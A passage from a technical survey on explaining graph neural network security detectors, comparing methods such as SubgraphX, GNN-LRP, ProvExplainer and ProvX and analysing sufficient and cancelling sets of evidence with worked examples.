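These group scores also equal the sums of the members' own Shapley values, as they do whenever parts interact at most in pairs. Scoring the group as a unit gives a different answer only if some interaction involves at least two parts inside the group and at least one outside. Suppose an alarm score of 1 requires three function calls together. Each call then has a Shapley value of 1/3, but two of them treated as one player get 1/2 instead of 2/3, because the pair and the third call are both needed and so share the score equally.

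Yuan and colleagues tested SubgraphX on molecules, sentences and synthetic graphs. Removing its subgraphs changed the predictions more than removing those of GNNExplainer or PGExplainer in five of six experiments, when all methods selected about equally much. They measured the cost on 50 molecules with an average of 25 atoms:

| Method | Time per graph | Fidelity (drop after removal) |
|---|---|---|
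| Search with exact Shapley values | over 10 hours | not available |
| Search with 1,000 samples from the whole graph | 865 s | 0.53 |
| SubgraphX (100 samples from nearby nodes) | 78 s | 0.55 |
| GNNExplainer | 16 s | 0.19 |
| PGExplainer | 0.02 s, after 362 s of training | 0.18 |

They attribute the elevenfold speed-up over the second row to using only nearby nodes. Most of it probably comes from taking a tenth as many samples, although the restriction to nearby nodes may be why so few are enough. Pruning well-connected nodes first cut the time from 107 seconds to 22, but it also lowered fidelity from 0.66 to 0.61.

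Security graphs are far larger than these molecules. SubgraphX was by far the slowest method in Herath and colleagues' malware tests. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2022) left it out of their comparison in *Faithful Explanations for Deep Graph Models* because it needed over ten minutes per node on a citation network. With 20 passes and 12 options per step, the search covers a tiny fraction of a large program's subgraphs, so the best one it finds may be a poor explanation.

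### Walks: following evidence through the layers

A group can also be a walk, which is a path that information takes through the network. In the two-layer chain that illustrated GraphMask, from a password file through a shell to a suspicious process, the edge from the shell to the process carries both the shell's own features and information from the file. One score for that edge cannot separate the two. *Higher-Order Explanations of Graph Neural Networks via Relevant Walks* (Schnake, Eberle and colleagues, 2020) presents GNN-LRP, which scores them separately, as two walks.

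A walk consists of one node per layer, from the input to the output, so a network with T layers has walks of T steps. Many networks include each node in its own update, so a walk can stay at the same node for a step. In the example, file → shell → process and shell → shell → process are both walks.

Edges act together because each layer multiplies a message by the weight of the edge it crosses, so a message that crosses two edges in succession is proportional to the product of their weights. If a network has no constant terms and uses activation functions such as ReLU, its output is exactly a sum of terms, each belonging to a collection of T edges. Walks divide these terms further by the order in which the message crosses the edges.

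To compute a walk's score, GNN-LRP starts with the output and works backwards along the walk. At each layer it divides the relevance of a unit k among the units that feed it. The share of unit j is

λ_JK h_j w′_jk / (sum of the same product over all units that feed k)

Here λ_JK is the weight of the edge between their nodes J and K, h_j is the activation of unit j, and w′_jk is the network's weight w_jk plus γ max(0, w_jk). A larger γ emphasizes positive contributions more and makes the result less noisy. Only the relevance that reaches the next node of the walk continues to the layer below.

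Scoring walks this way takes one backward pass per walk, and the number of walks grows exponentially with the network's depth. If every node has ten neighbours and also passes a message to itself, 11³ = 1,331 walks end at each node of a three-layer network. *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2026) gives algorithms that find the most relevant walks in polynomial time, though the version for walks between whole nodes is approximate. *Efficient Higher-order Subgraph Attribution via Message Passing* (2026) uses the network's layer-by-layer structure to sum the relevance of all walks inside a subgraph without listing them.

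Schnake and colleagues tested the scores by adding nodes to an empty graph in the order that should raise the network's output fastest, and by removing them in the order that should change the output least. GNN-LRP did best on nearly every network, but often by a small margin. On one synthetic task, the average output while adding nodes was 2.72 with GNN-LRP's order, 2.65 with GNNExplainer's and 0.75 with a random order. GNNExplainer did slightly better than GNN-LRP when adding words to sentences in a sentiment task.

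For the sentiment model, the walks showed that the GNN had correctly combined "didn't" with the "like" that came after it, whereas a model that only counts words treated "like" as positive. The walks also showed that the GNN wrongly treated one actor's name as evidence of a good review and another's as evidence of a bad one.

Walks do not capture every joint effect. The example detector has a single layer, so each of its walks is a single edge. No walk contains both the spawn and the read, because those edges meet at S instead of following one another. The detector's formula also contains the constant −1, which makes the two edges depend on each other, and the exact decomposition into walks assumes no such constants. Walks would give an analyst a good account of how evidence reached a node, but not of how the node combined it.

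### Granular balls: grouping first, scoring afterwards

*Towards Faithful Graph Explanations with Synergistic Edge Effects via Granular Balls* (Chen, Xia and colleagues, 2026) presents SeeExplainer, which reverses the order by dividing the graph into groups before querying the model about them. The motivating example is the nitro group in a molecule, whose edges contribute more together than the sum of their separate contributions.

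The groups, which they call granular balls, start from the √n best-connected nodes of a graph with n nodes. Every other node joins a centre by breadth-first search, which spreads outwards one step at a time. The method then tries to split each ball around its two best-connected nodes. It accepts the split if

E₁/V₁ + E₂/V₂ > E/V

where E and V count the edges and nodes of the ball, and the subscripts refer to its two halves. Once no ball can be split further, SeeExplainer removes each ball in turn, and each edge between balls, and records how far the model's output falls. It keeps those whose removal has a larger effect than the average single edge.

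The grouping doesn't depend on the model, so the balls are guesses about which edges act together. The splitting rule can also separate parts that act together. A ring of six atoms has six edges and a ratio of 1, while two chains of three atoms have ratios of 2/3 each, which add up to 1.33. The rule would cut the ring in half, although Muschalik and colleagues found a network that responded to all six atoms together. In the example detector, each neighbour of S is connected only to S, so the choice of second centre among them is arbitrary. If it is W or F, the spawn and the read end up in different units.

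Chen and colleagues interpret a score above the threshold as a sign that the edges in a ball reinforce each other. But if each edge independently lowers the output by 1, a ball with two edges lowers it by 2 and easily passes the threshold.

SeeExplainer still had the highest reported fidelity for every combination of ten datasets and two types of network. Fidelity was measured as the change after removing the explanation minus the change after keeping only the explanation. For one network on the Mutagenicity dataset, it was 78.6%, against 55.6% for the next best method. Both kinds of unit were necessary. On the smaller MUTAG dataset, fidelity was 64.2% with balls and connecting edges, 16.1% with balls alone and 11.5% with connecting edges alone.

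SeeExplainer's lead may be partly due to the size of its explanations. Chen and colleagues averaged each method's fidelity over five size limits, but SeeExplainer chooses its own size and returns the same explanation at every limit. Its fidelity therefore hardly varied between limits, which they report as stability. A fair comparison would let the other methods select as much of the graph as SeeExplainer did.

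When the natural groups are already known, a method can use them instead of guessing. In *Stratified GNN Explanations through Sufficient Expansion*, Ji, Shi and colleagues take clusters from domain knowledge, such as the building units of a crystal, and learn scores for the links between clusters. Programs also have natural groups, since basic blocks belong to functions and functions to modules. A score for a function would be easier to interpret than one for the neighborhood around a well-connected block.

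### ProvExplainer: recurring patterns in provenance graphs

Analysts also recognize certain combinations of events from earlier attacks. ProvExplainer, by Mukherjee, Wiedemeier and colleagues (2024) in *Interpreting GNN-based IDS Detections Using Provenance Graph Structural Features*, uses such combinations to explain detectors that label whole provenance graphs. It does this with a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the detector.

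The method first mines the training graphs for small subgraphs that recur. It gives each pattern a score for malicious graphs and another for benign ones:

score = 0.2 × diversity + 0.4 × coverage + 0.1 × size + 0.3 × support

Diversity reflects the variety of node and edge types, coverage is the share of graphs that contain the pattern, and support is how often the pattern occurs within a graph. The patterns with the largest difference between the two scores become inputs to the surrogate. The surrogate also uses six measures of the whole graph's structure, such as the number of triangles and the clustering coefficient, which is high when a node's neighbours are linked to each other.

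The surrogate is a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests on these inputs, trained on the detector's predictions rather than the true labels. To explain an alarm, ProvExplainer follows the graph's path through the tree and reports the processes, files and addresses in the patterns tested along it. Patterns tested near the root rank highest. The explanation is invalid if the tree disagrees with the detector. If the path tests only whole-graph measures, ProvExplainer has no particular nodes to report.

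One recorded attack began when an employee followed a link in a phishing email. Firefox downloaded a Trojan, which copied itself under harmless names, and the copies read sensitive files. The tree relied on the clustering coefficient and two patterns. In one, a process writes the malicious file and several processes named "firefox" read it. In the other, several copies read the same system file. GNNExplainer found the initial download but missed later stages. SubgraphX found the copies but missed the step that wrote the file. PGExplainer highlighted a harmless program that the organisers had used to simulate office work.

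Mukherjee and colleagues measured agreement between the tree and the detector with an F1 score weighted by class. For a graph attention network, the score averaged 0.93 on recorded attacks from a DARPA exercise, 0.95 on simulated intrusions into company networks, and 0.98 on malware that impersonates ordinary programs. The DARPA average is based on few alarms, because each of the three datasets has between 8 and 13 malicious graphs and at least 954 benign ones. The malware average covers twelve impersonated programs, but the published graph statistics contain only six distinct sets of numbers, so either some of the data or some of the table entries are duplicates.

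Removing the nodes that ProvExplainer selected changed the detector's predictions up to 29% more often than removing those selected by the other explainers. Its selections also matched documented parts of the attacks with up to 27% higher precision and up to 25% higher recall. On average, the selected nodes were 2.2 steps from the documented nodes in the DARPA graphs, compared with 2.4 for SubgraphX and 3.3 for GNNExplainer. Mukherjee and colleagues call this distance "human actionability", though it measures positions in a graph, not analysts' work.

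They also report that removing random unselected nodes rarely changed the prediction. This does not show that the selected nodes are sufficient, because the test leaves most of the graph's several hundred nodes in place.

### When a surrogate's reasons are the detector's own

The matches with documented attacks are weak evidence of how the detector works. ProvExplainer chooses its patterns because they distinguish malicious graphs from benign ones, so they tend to involve the attacker's files and processes regardless of what the detector uses. High agreement between the tree and the detector is better evidence, but two models can agree on every recorded graph while using different patterns.

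For example, suppose that in the collected data, every process that a web server spawned and that read a sensitive file had also contacted an external address. A tree with the single rule "spawn and read, therefore alarm" would then agree perfectly with the example detector on that data. But if both receive edges were deleted from the graph of S, the detector would stop raising an alarm while the tree would continue.

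Wang and colleagues propose a stricter standard that would catch this. They compare how the two models respond to small changes in the input. If F is the detector, p the surrogate, G the graph and G′ an altered copy, the surrogate's unfaithfulness is the average over many copies of

[(p(G) − p(G′)) − (F(G) − F(G′))]²

If an alarm counts as 1 and no alarm as 0, the copy without receive edges contributes (0 − 1)² = 1, even though the models agree on the original graph. Wang and colleagues apply the same standard to subgraph explanations and show that they can also fail it. A subgraph containing only the spawn, the read and one receive edge keeps the example detector's score at 2. Deleting the receive edge from this subgraph stops the alarm, but deleting it from the full graph has no effect.

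By this standard, the best evidence for ProvExplainer is the removal test, because it measures how the detector itself changes its output when it loses the nodes the tree identified. The test supports the choice of nodes more than the reason given for it, since removing the processes in a file-sharing pattern also removes their names and all their other connections, any of which the detector may have used. ProvExplainer leaves out text attributes such as file names, partly because attackers can change them more easily than structure. If a detector relies on those names, the tree can describe only the structure that occurs with them.

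Mukherjee and colleagues acknowledge that ProvExplainer is unlikely to explain attacks whose patterns are absent from the training data. SubgraphX and GNNExplainer do not rely on a list of known patterns and can select any part of a new graph. An analyst would therefore do better to start with one of them for an unfamiliar alarm, and to use ProvExplainer when the attack resembles known ones.

### Roles inside the group

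A subgraph can identify a combination that a list of single parts cannot, such as a download followed by copying and reading. But its score applies to the whole combination, and the members may have very different roles. In the group of W, F and N1, the alarm depends on W and F, while N2 could replace N1. The group's single score of 1.5 does not show this difference.

Some nodes or edges in the subgraph may have no role. SubgraphX selects nodes and includes the edges between them, so a subgraph with W and S contains both the spawn and the pipe, even though the pipe carries no evidence. Because subgraphs must be connected, a node can also be included only because it links two others.

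Once a method has narrowed a large graph to a small group, an analyst can examine that group in detail. Ten edges have 1,024 subsets, few enough to run the model on each one and compute every interaction. The result depends on what happens to the rest of the graph during these runs. N1 contributes nothing to the group of W, F and N1 while N2 stays in place, but becomes necessary for the alarm when N2 is absent.

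## Parts that sustain an alarm and parts whose removal cancels it

The example detector has only five edges, so one can run it on all 32 subsets of them. Six subsets raise the alarm, and each of the six contains the spawn, the read and at least one receive edge. The runs produce two lists of minimal sets, meaning sets from which no edge can be left out:

| Sets that sustain the alarm on their own | Sets whose removal cancels the alarm |
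|---|---|
| spawn, read, receive from N1 | spawn |
| spawn, read, receive from N2 | read |
| | receive from N1, receive from N2 |

Removing either the spawn or the read cancels the alarm, but keeping only those two gives f = 1, which isn't enough to sustain it. A list of only the indispensable edges would leave out the external traffic. An analyst who saw only the first sustaining set might think the edge from N1 was indispensable, but the alarm continues without it.

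The two lists are the same for nodes, with W, F, N1 and N2 in place of the edges. The lists for feature columns differ slightly because the two addresses share the column "external". Blanking any one of the three columns cancels the alarm, and only all three together sustain it.

Either list determines the other. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues, 2020) proved this for classifiers in general. A "why?" explanation is a minimal set of input values that fixes the prediction whatever the other values are. A "why not?" explanation is a minimal set of values whose change can alter the prediction. Each "why?" explanation is a minimal set that shares at least one member with every "why not?" explanation, and vice versa.

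We can apply this to a graph by treating each edge as an input that is either present or absent. If a set of edges contains neither receive edge, deleting both receive edges leaves the set intact but stops the alarm, so the set does not sustain it. If a set contains at least one edge from every cancelling set, no deletion outside it can stop the alarm. Picking one edge from each row of the right-hand column gives exactly the two sets on the left.

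### Trivial and prime-implicant explanations

With a larger graph or a more complicated detector, "enough for the alarm" can mean two things. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues, 2025) defines both. Let g be the detector, G the input graph and R a subgraph of G.

- R is a *trivial explanation* if g(R) = g(G) and no subgraph with fewer parts has this property.
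- R is a *prime-implicant explanation* if g(R′) = g(G) for every R′ that contains R and lies within G, and no smaller part of R has this property.

A trivial explanation only has to preserve the model's prediction on its own, while a prime-implicant explanation must also preserve it whichever other parts of the graph are added back.

Trivial explanations matter because many methods search for them. Azzolin and colleagues study self-explainable GNNs, in which one network selects a subgraph and another predicts the label from that subgraph alone. Training penalises wrong labels and large selections. If the model is always right and either keeps or drops each edge completely, only the size penalty remains, so the best selection is the smallest subgraph that keeps the label. They expect their findings to apply to GNNExplainer and PGExplainer too, which optimise a similar objective.

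The paper then proves that trivial explanations can fail to distinguish two detectors with different rules. One detector raises an alarm if the graph contains any edge, and the other does so only if every node has an edge. A GNN can compute either rule. Only the first detector raises an alarm for a graph with two connected nodes and one isolated node, because the isolated node has no edge.

Suppose both detectors raise an alarm on the same graph. If we keep any one edge and its two end nodes and delete everything else, both still raise the alarm, because the remaining graph contains an edge and each of its nodes has one. No smaller part of the graph sustains the alarm, so the trivial explanations for both detectors are the graph's individual edges.

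If neither detector raises an alarm, the graph has no edges, and any single node is a trivial explanation for either detector. The two detectors therefore have the same trivial explanations on every graph where they agree, so an analyst cannot use these explanations to learn which rule a detector follows.

Prime-implicant explanations distinguish the rule "some edge exists" from the rule "every node has an edge". In a triangle, any one edge guarantees the first rule, but the third node could still lose both of its edges. Guaranteeing the second rule takes two edges, which together touch all three nodes.

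This extra information makes the explanations longer. In a graph of 1,000 nodes, it takes at least 500 edges to touch every node, which is too many for an analyst to read. Checking that R is a prime-implicant explanation can also require running the detector on every graph between R and G. With 30 edges outside R, that is about a billion runs.

### Detectors that look for a pattern

The choice of definition matters less for a detector that only checks whether a pattern, or motif, is present. If a subgraph contains the pattern, so does every larger graph that includes that subgraph, so restoring removed parts does not change the prediction. Azzolin and colleagues prove that, for such a detector, every trivial explanation of a positive prediction is also a prime-implicant explanation. The example detector behaves this way on the graph of S. Its pattern is a spawn from a web-facing node, a read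 from a sensitive node and a receipt from an external node, and both sustaining sets in the table satisfy both definitions.

The reverse doesn't always hold, because trivial explanations include only the smallest subgraphs. Suppose an alarm goes off if a program contains block A, or if it contains both B and C, and a program contains all three. A is the only trivial explanation, while B and C together form a second prime-implicant explanation. If an analyst finds that A is harmless and removes it, the alarm continues because of B and C, which are not in the trivial explanation.

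A part that is enough for the alarm can still be unnecessary. For example, if a detector raises an alarm whenever a graph contains an edge, no single edge is necessary in a graph with several. According to Azzolin and colleagues, an explanation is fully sufficient if it contains at least one prime-implicant explanation, but deleting parts of it can change the prediction only if it shares a part with every prime-implicant explanation. The receive edge from N1 fails the second condition, because the spawn, the read and the edge from N2 form a prime-implicant explanation without it.

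A short explanation can't always show everything that supports an alarm. If a malicious program contains 50 copies of a suspicious call and any one of them is enough to sustain the alarm, a minimal sustaining set contains one call and a minimal cancelling set contains all 50. An analyst needs the first set to see what kind of evidence the detector used and the second to see how much of it there is.

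### Alarms caused by something missing

Many bugs consist of a missing operation, such as a copy into a buffer with no check on the input's length. A simple detector for this bug could give each node in a code graph the score

ReLU(a − k)

where a is 1 if the node copies data and 0 otherwise, and k is the number of length checks linked to it. The detector adds up the node scores and raises an alarm if the total is at least 1.

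Suppose a function contains a copy A with one check and a copy B with none. A scores ReLU(1 − 1) = 0 and B scores ReLU(1 − 0) = 1, so the detector raises an alarm. B is a trivial explanation because it scores 1 in isolation. A is also a trivial explanation, because isolating it removes its check and raises its score to 1. The method that looks for the smallest sufficient subgraph could therefore direct the analyst to A, the copy that the programmer had protected.

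Azzolin and colleagues describe the same problem using a graph with two connected nodes and one isolated node. A detector that requires every node to have an edge rejects this graph. A user would expect the explanation to be the isolated node, but any of the three nodes is a trivial explanation, because each is isolated once the other two are removed.

The prime-implicant definition identifies the right node in both cases. Copy A fails because restoring its check brings the total to 0, while copy B passes because the function contains no check for it. Deleting B also cancels the alarm, so a deletion test would find it too, as long as the function has only one unchecked copy.

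These results identify B, but none of them shows that the problem is the missing check, which can't receive a score because it is not in the graph. A programmer who sees B highlighted still has to work out what is wrong with it.

In *What is Missing?*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) study this in image classifiers. They say a unit encodes the absence of a concept if the concept's presence would lower the unit's activation. Such a unit can combine a negative weight on the concept with a positive input from elsewhere. The formula for copies has this form, with −k as the negative part and a as the positive one. Attribution methods miss the effect because they score only what the input contains.

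They address this by computing the scores for the same label on inputs from other classes. For the bug detector, this means explaining the "vulnerable" score of safe functions. If a safe function contains one copy and one check, deleting the check raises the total from 0 to 1, so the check gets a deletion score of −1. The negative score shows that checks count against the alarm. An explainer that discards signs or sets negative values to zero would lose this.

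Hesse and colleagues warn that a negative score doesn't by itself prove that the network encodes an absence, and they tested the method on images rather than graphs. Showing that a detector responds to missing checks also doesn't establish that it flagged this function because copy B has none. The most direct test is to add the check to the function and run the detector again.

Most counterfactual explainers for graphs can't suggest additions. Villia, Gouidis and Trahanias (2026) note in *A Comparative Study of Counterfactual Explainers for Graph Neural Networks* that several well-known methods only remove edges, so they can only return subgraphs of the input. On the buggy function, such a method can cancel the alarm only by somehow cutting B out of the code, although fixing the bug requires adding something.

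Villia and colleagues use a network of drug interactions to show what additions offer. A model predicts that drugs A and B are safe together, but it would predict a raised risk of an allergic reaction if the network also contained an interaction between A and a third drug, C. The explanation is this missing edge, which gives a doctor whose patient already takes C a reason to investigate.

Newer methods search for such edits. *Beyond Edge Deletion* (2026) uses the model's gradients to guide edge additions, edge deletions and changes to node features. *ATEX-CF* (2026) uses techniques from adversarial attacks to find additions with a large effect. But the search is much harder, because a function with 100 statements has 9,900 possible directed edges between them, most of which would make no sense in a program. Villia and colleagues include a baseline that tries all combinations of up to two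 additions and two deletions, but note that its results are often implausible.

Adding edges may not be enough. If a function contains no length check, there is no check node to connect to B, so the explainer also has to add a node with suitable features. A more practical option for code is to insert a check in the source and rebuild the graph. This ensures that the result is a program, but someone has to guess which check is missing.

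### A separate channel for rules

Azzolin and colleagues respond to the limits of subgraphs with a different kind of model. Their dual-channel GNN combines a self-explainable GNN, which looks for patterns in the structure, with a simple model whose rule a person can read:

prediction = aggr(g₁(G), g₂(G))

g₁ is the self-explainable GNN and g₂ is the readable model. In the experiments, g₂ adds up the features of all nodes and applies a linear rule to the totals. The function aggr is a small network trained to use only the necessary channels, and its weights show which channels it uses.

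One synthetic task was to decide whether red or blue nodes were more common in a graph. No small subgraph explains the answer well, because it depends on every node. The dual-channel models relied on the rule channel alone and reached 100% accuracy. Another task was to decide whether a graph had both a cycle and at least two red nodes. The models used both channels for this task, and removing either one reduced their accuracy to between 50% and 60%, where guessing would give 50%.

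The second channel also sometimes helped on unfamiliar graphs. One model's accuracy on the cycle task rose from 55% to 93% on graphs larger than those in training, but the same model's accuracy fell from 62% to 43% on one altered version of a task based only on structure. On the five real datasets of molecules, text and images, the second channel changed the results by at most two points.

A rule channel could learn to detect missing checks by raising an alarm when a function has more copies than checks. This rule is a clearer explanation than a highlighted subgraph, and it correctly flags the function with A and B. It would miss a function in which A has two checks and B has none, because the totals are equal. It also can't show which copy lacks a check, since that depends on the edges.

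The dual-channel model has to be trained as the detector from the start, so it doesn't explain alarms from a detector that is already in use.

### CF-GNNExplainer: the fewest deletions

For an existing detector, an analyst can search for a cancelling set directly. Lucic, ter Hoeve and colleagues (2021), in *CF-GNNExplainer*, do this for labels on nodes. They start with all edges in place and learn a number for each one, which a threshold turns into "keep" or "delete". The loss is

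L = L_pred + β L_dist

L_pred pushes the network away from its original prediction and becomes zero once the prediction has changed. L_dist counts the deleted edges. The method runs for up to 500 rounds and returns the smallest set of deletions that changed the prediction.

Unlike GNNExplainer, CF-GNNExplainer sets the number of edges itself. On three synthetic datasets, it deleted between 1.5 and 2.4 edges on average. For nodes whose correct explanation was known, at least 94% of the deleted edges belonged to that explanation. But for 7%, 21% and 39% of the nodes in the three datasets, it found no set of edges whose deletion changed the prediction.

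For the example detector, the smallest deletion that cancels the alarm is either the spawn or the read. The method would return one of them and omit the other, along with the two receive edges. Either answer is correct, but an analyst who sees only "delete the spawn" learns nothing about the password file or the external addresses.

A deletion may also cancel the alarm only if nothing else changes. Without the spawn, w + c − 1 = 0 and the alarm stops. If S then read a second sensitive file, c would rise to 2 and w + c − 1 to 1, and the alarm would return. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) distinguishes changes that make a different prediction possible from changes that guarantee it. For a guarantee, the explanation also lists the inputs that must keep their present values. The paper tests the method on tree ensembles and ordinary neural networks,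 so how much computation it would need for a GNN on a large provenance graph is unknown.

### ProvX: cancelling sets for intrusion alerts

ProvX, by Wu and colleagues, applies the search for cancelling sets to provenance graphs. It works on alarms that cover a whole subgraph. ProvX is a different system from PROVEX, the tool for explaining Kairos.

Like GNNExplainer, ProvX learns a mask value m between 0 and 1 for each edge. Its main loss has two parts:

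L = α × P(malicious | masked graph) + (1 − α) × distance(mask, original graph)

The first part falls as the detector becomes less confident in the alarm. The second part, a cross-entropy, keeps the changes small. An existing edge with mask value m contributes −log m, which is zero at m = 1 and grows as m falls. The parameter α sets the balance between the two parts.

Wu and colleagues add a third term to stabilise the result. ProvX records every mask value after 60% of the 200 training rounds, then penalises changes to those that were below 0.05 or above 0.95. This keeps values near 0 or 1 stable while the others continue to change. After training, ProvX ranks the edges by 1 − m and returns the top K.

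Their worked example is the malicious browser extension attack described earlier. The alarm stopped only when they deleted both a shell edge and the edge by which the extension, pass_mgr, launched a program called gtcache.

Any set of edges that sustains this alarm whatever else is deleted must contain at least one edge of the pair, by the rule that links the two lists. Wu and colleagues call the pair minimal. In their trials, deleting only the shell edge didn't stop the alarm, but they don't describe a trial that deletes only the launch edge. If that deletion also stopped the alarm, the shell edge would be unnecessary and the pair wouldn't be minimal.

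ProvX's loss can itself produce sets that are larger than necessary. In the example detector, masks of 0.7 on both the spawn and the read give f = 0.4 + 1 = 1.4 and cancel the alarm, with a distance penalty of −2 log 0.7 = 0.71. Lowering only the spawn's mask to 0.4 gives the same score but a penalty of −log 0.4 = 0.92. The solution with the smaller penalty weakens both edges equally, although deleting either one would be enough. The final list doesn't correct this, because its length depends on the analyst's choice of K, not on how few deletions would work.

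### How often the alerts flip

To test the lists, Wu and colleagues intervened on the top K edges of each alert and counted how often the detector changed its prediction to benign. They used OpTC, which contains logs from about 1,000 computers, and three attack recordings from another DARPA programme, TC E3. For each dataset, they trained detectors with three common GNN designs.

| Detector | OpTC, 10 edges | Cadets, 30 edges | Theia, 30 edges | Trace, 30 edges |
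|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 19% | 39% | 32% | 35% |
| GAT | 59% | 45% | 44% | 47% |
| GraphSAGE | 77% | 49% | 46% | 58% |

With GraphSAGE, the most accurate detector on OpTC, removing ten edges flipped 77% of the alerts on that dataset, and removing 30 edges flipped 46% to 58% on TC E3. Removing 20 edges on OpTC raised the rate to 82%. Wu and colleagues caution against removing many more than this, since removing a large part of any graph will change the prediction.

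However, the test also suppresses the features of the nodes at both ends of each edge it deletes, so a list of ten edges can suppress the features of up to 20 nodes. Wu and colleagues justify this as removing the local evidence along with the event. But a node's features reach the detector through all its edges, not only the selected one.

The pipe in the example detector shows how this can mislead. Deleting the pipe alone changes nothing, but also suppressing the features of W and S removes "web-facing". The spawn's message then becomes zero, so the score falls to 1 and the alarm stops. The pipe would therefore pass the flip test even though it has no effect on the alarm. The rates in the table measure the importance of the selected edges and their end nodes together, and deleting the edges alone might flip far fewer alerts.

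A fairer test of the edges would delete them and leave all features in place. The gap between the two flip rates would show how much of the effect comes from the nodes. It would also help to compare these edges with randomly chosen ones treated the same way. Wu and colleagues compare ProvX only with other explainers, whose flip rates were lower.

### Attack steps and reasons for an alarm

Wu and colleagues also compared the selected edges with the attack steps that experts had labelled. With GraphSAGE on OpTC, only about one in eight selected edges belonged to a labelled step (precision 0.13), but the selected edges included most of the labelled steps (recall 0.70).

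On TC E3, the pattern was reversed. Between 94% and 98% of the selected edges were attack steps, but these edges covered only 29% to 33% of all the labelled steps.

Much of this difference comes from the number of steps there were to find. A list of ten edges with a precision of 0.13 contains about 1.3 labelled steps. If that is 70% of the total, a typical OpTC alert has only about two, and even a perfect list of ten would have a precision of about 0.2. The same calculation gives roughly 90 labelled steps per alert on TC E3, far more than 30 edges could cover. (These are rough figures, because precision and recall are averages over many alerts.)

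The results still show that an attack step is not necessarily a reason for an alarm, or the reverse. The lists for OpTC consisted mostly of edges that no expert had labelled, yet removing them flipped 77% of the alerts. Wu and colleagues suggest that these unlabelled edges may have been crucial to the alarm without being part of the attack. In TC E3, about half of the alerts remained after the listed edges were removed, even though almost all of those edges were attack steps. Wu and colleagues point to busy processes such as the web server Nginx, which have too many interactions for a list of 30 edges to cover. This resembles the case of the two receive edges, but with dozens of edges that can substitute for one another.

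ProvX's explicit search for parts whose removal cancels the alarm made little difference to how well it located the attack. On OpTC with GraphSAGE, ProvX had a precision of 0.131, compared with 0.130 for SubgraphX and 0.125 for GNNExplainer.

### Why a flipped prediction is not a stopped attack

ProvX looks for the few events whose removal would matter most, and Wu and colleagues present the selected edges as candidates for blocking. This resembles an analyst's choice of which process to kill or which connection to close. But ProvX removes events from a record that the detector reads, which is different from preventing them on a computer.

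Blocking a real event also prevents everything that depended on it. If pass_mgr had never launched gtcache, gtcache could not have contacted the attacker's server. The edited graph omits the launch but keeps the connection. The detector classifies this graph as benign, although it shows a sequence of events that could not have happened and still includes part of the attack.

A deletion can also remove the detector's evidence and leave the attacker in control. Blocking both external addresses would cancel the alarm on S, but the web server would still have spawned S, S would still have read the password file, and the attacker could still send commands to S through the pipe. Closing the pipe might do more to stop the attack, but it would not change the detector's score.

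The flip test assumes that the rest of the graph stays as recorded, but attackers can change their methods. If an analyst blocks two known addresses, the attacker may switch to a third.

An attacker who knows the cancelling sets could use them to avoid detection by achieving what those edges did in another way. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this risk but argue that defenders are more likely than attackers to have the necessary logs and access to the detector.

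Attackers can also hide an attack by adding events. Wu and colleagues inserted harmless-looking activity into malicious graphs until the detector classified them as benign. They then ran ProvX in reverse to find edges whose removal would restore the alarm. Retraining the detector on these graphs, both with and without those edges, raised its recall on the disguised attacks by 22%. For such a detector, the malicious part can trigger an alarm on its own but not in the full graph, which is the difference between trivial and prime-implicant explanations.

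Wu and colleagues therefore recommend ProvX as an aid for analysts, who should check each list before blocking anything. Lucic and colleagues give similar advice about counterfactual explanations in general, describing them as candidate changes whose feasibility depends on the setting. For automatic blocking, Wu and colleagues suggest a trial period in which the system records what it would have blocked without acting.

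## Converting scores from one level to another

Many tools compute scores for one kind of part and display them for another. For example, an explainer may score edges when a programmer wants to see lines of code or an incident responder wants a list of processes and files. The conversion is usually a line of arithmetic and easy to overlook, but it can change which part ranks first.

### From edges to nodes

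The simplest conversions combine the scores of all the edges that touch a node, by taking their sum, their mean or their maximum. Longa and colleagues use the mean, so that they can apply one test to explainers that score edges and explainers that score nodes. The rules can disagree badly when some nodes have far more edges than others:

| Node | Scores of its edges | Sum | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
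| busy process | 100 edges at 0.02 | 2 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| web server | one edge at 0.9, 99 at 0 | 0.9 | 0.009 | 0.9 |
| file | one edge at 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The sum ranks the busy process first, although none of its edges matters much. The mean ranks the web server last, although it took part in a decisive event. The maximum avoids both errors, but it would rank a process with a single edge scored 0.9 above one with ten edges scored 0.8.

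In the example detector, the deletion scores are 1 for the spawn and the read and 0 for the other three edges. The sum ranks S first with a score of 2, from which the analyst learns only that the flagged process is important. The mean gives F a score of 1 but W only 0.5, because W's score averages in the pipe's 0, even though deleting either node lowers f by the same amount.

*Evaluating Neighbor Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (2023) gives PGExplainer's score for an edge only to the node where the edge starts, on the reasoning that if a message is important, its sender's information must be too. In the example detector, this rule gives W and F a score of 1 and every other node 0, the same scores as deletion. The rule works less well in deeper networks. In the earlier chain from a password file through a shell to a process, the shell would get credit for information that came from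 the file.

For GNNExplainer, the same paper avoids conversion by learning a mask over nodes instead of edges. It ranks nodes by their mask values before the sigmoid function is applied, since the sigmoid squeezes high values together. For example, 5 and 8 become 0.993 and 0.9997.

### From nodes to edges

Ganz, Härterich and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Graph Neural Networks for Vulnerability Discovery*, score an edge by the harmonic mean of its two end nodes. If r(u) and r(v) are the node scores,

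score(u, v) = 2 r(u) r(v) / (r(u) + r(v))

An edge can be scored by taking the harmonic mean of the scores of the two nodes it connects. Nodes with scores of 0.9 and 0.1 give the edge 0.18, whereas the ordinary mean would give 0.5, so an edge ranks high only if both its nodes do. *Edge-Level Explanations for Graph Neural Networks by Extending Explainability Methods* (2021) instead adds the two node scores in a version of Grad-CAM for edges. Under that rule, an edge between nodes at 0.9 and 0.1 ranks as high as one between two nodes at 0.5.

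The harmonic mean fails on the example detector. Saliency gives W and F a score of 1 but S a score of 0, because the detector ignores S's own features. Since every edge ends at S, every edge gets 0. Adding the node scores instead gives 1 to the spawn and the read, but also to the pipe, which carries no evidence. Any rule that uses only the end nodes gives the spawn and the pipe the same score, as PGExplainer does.

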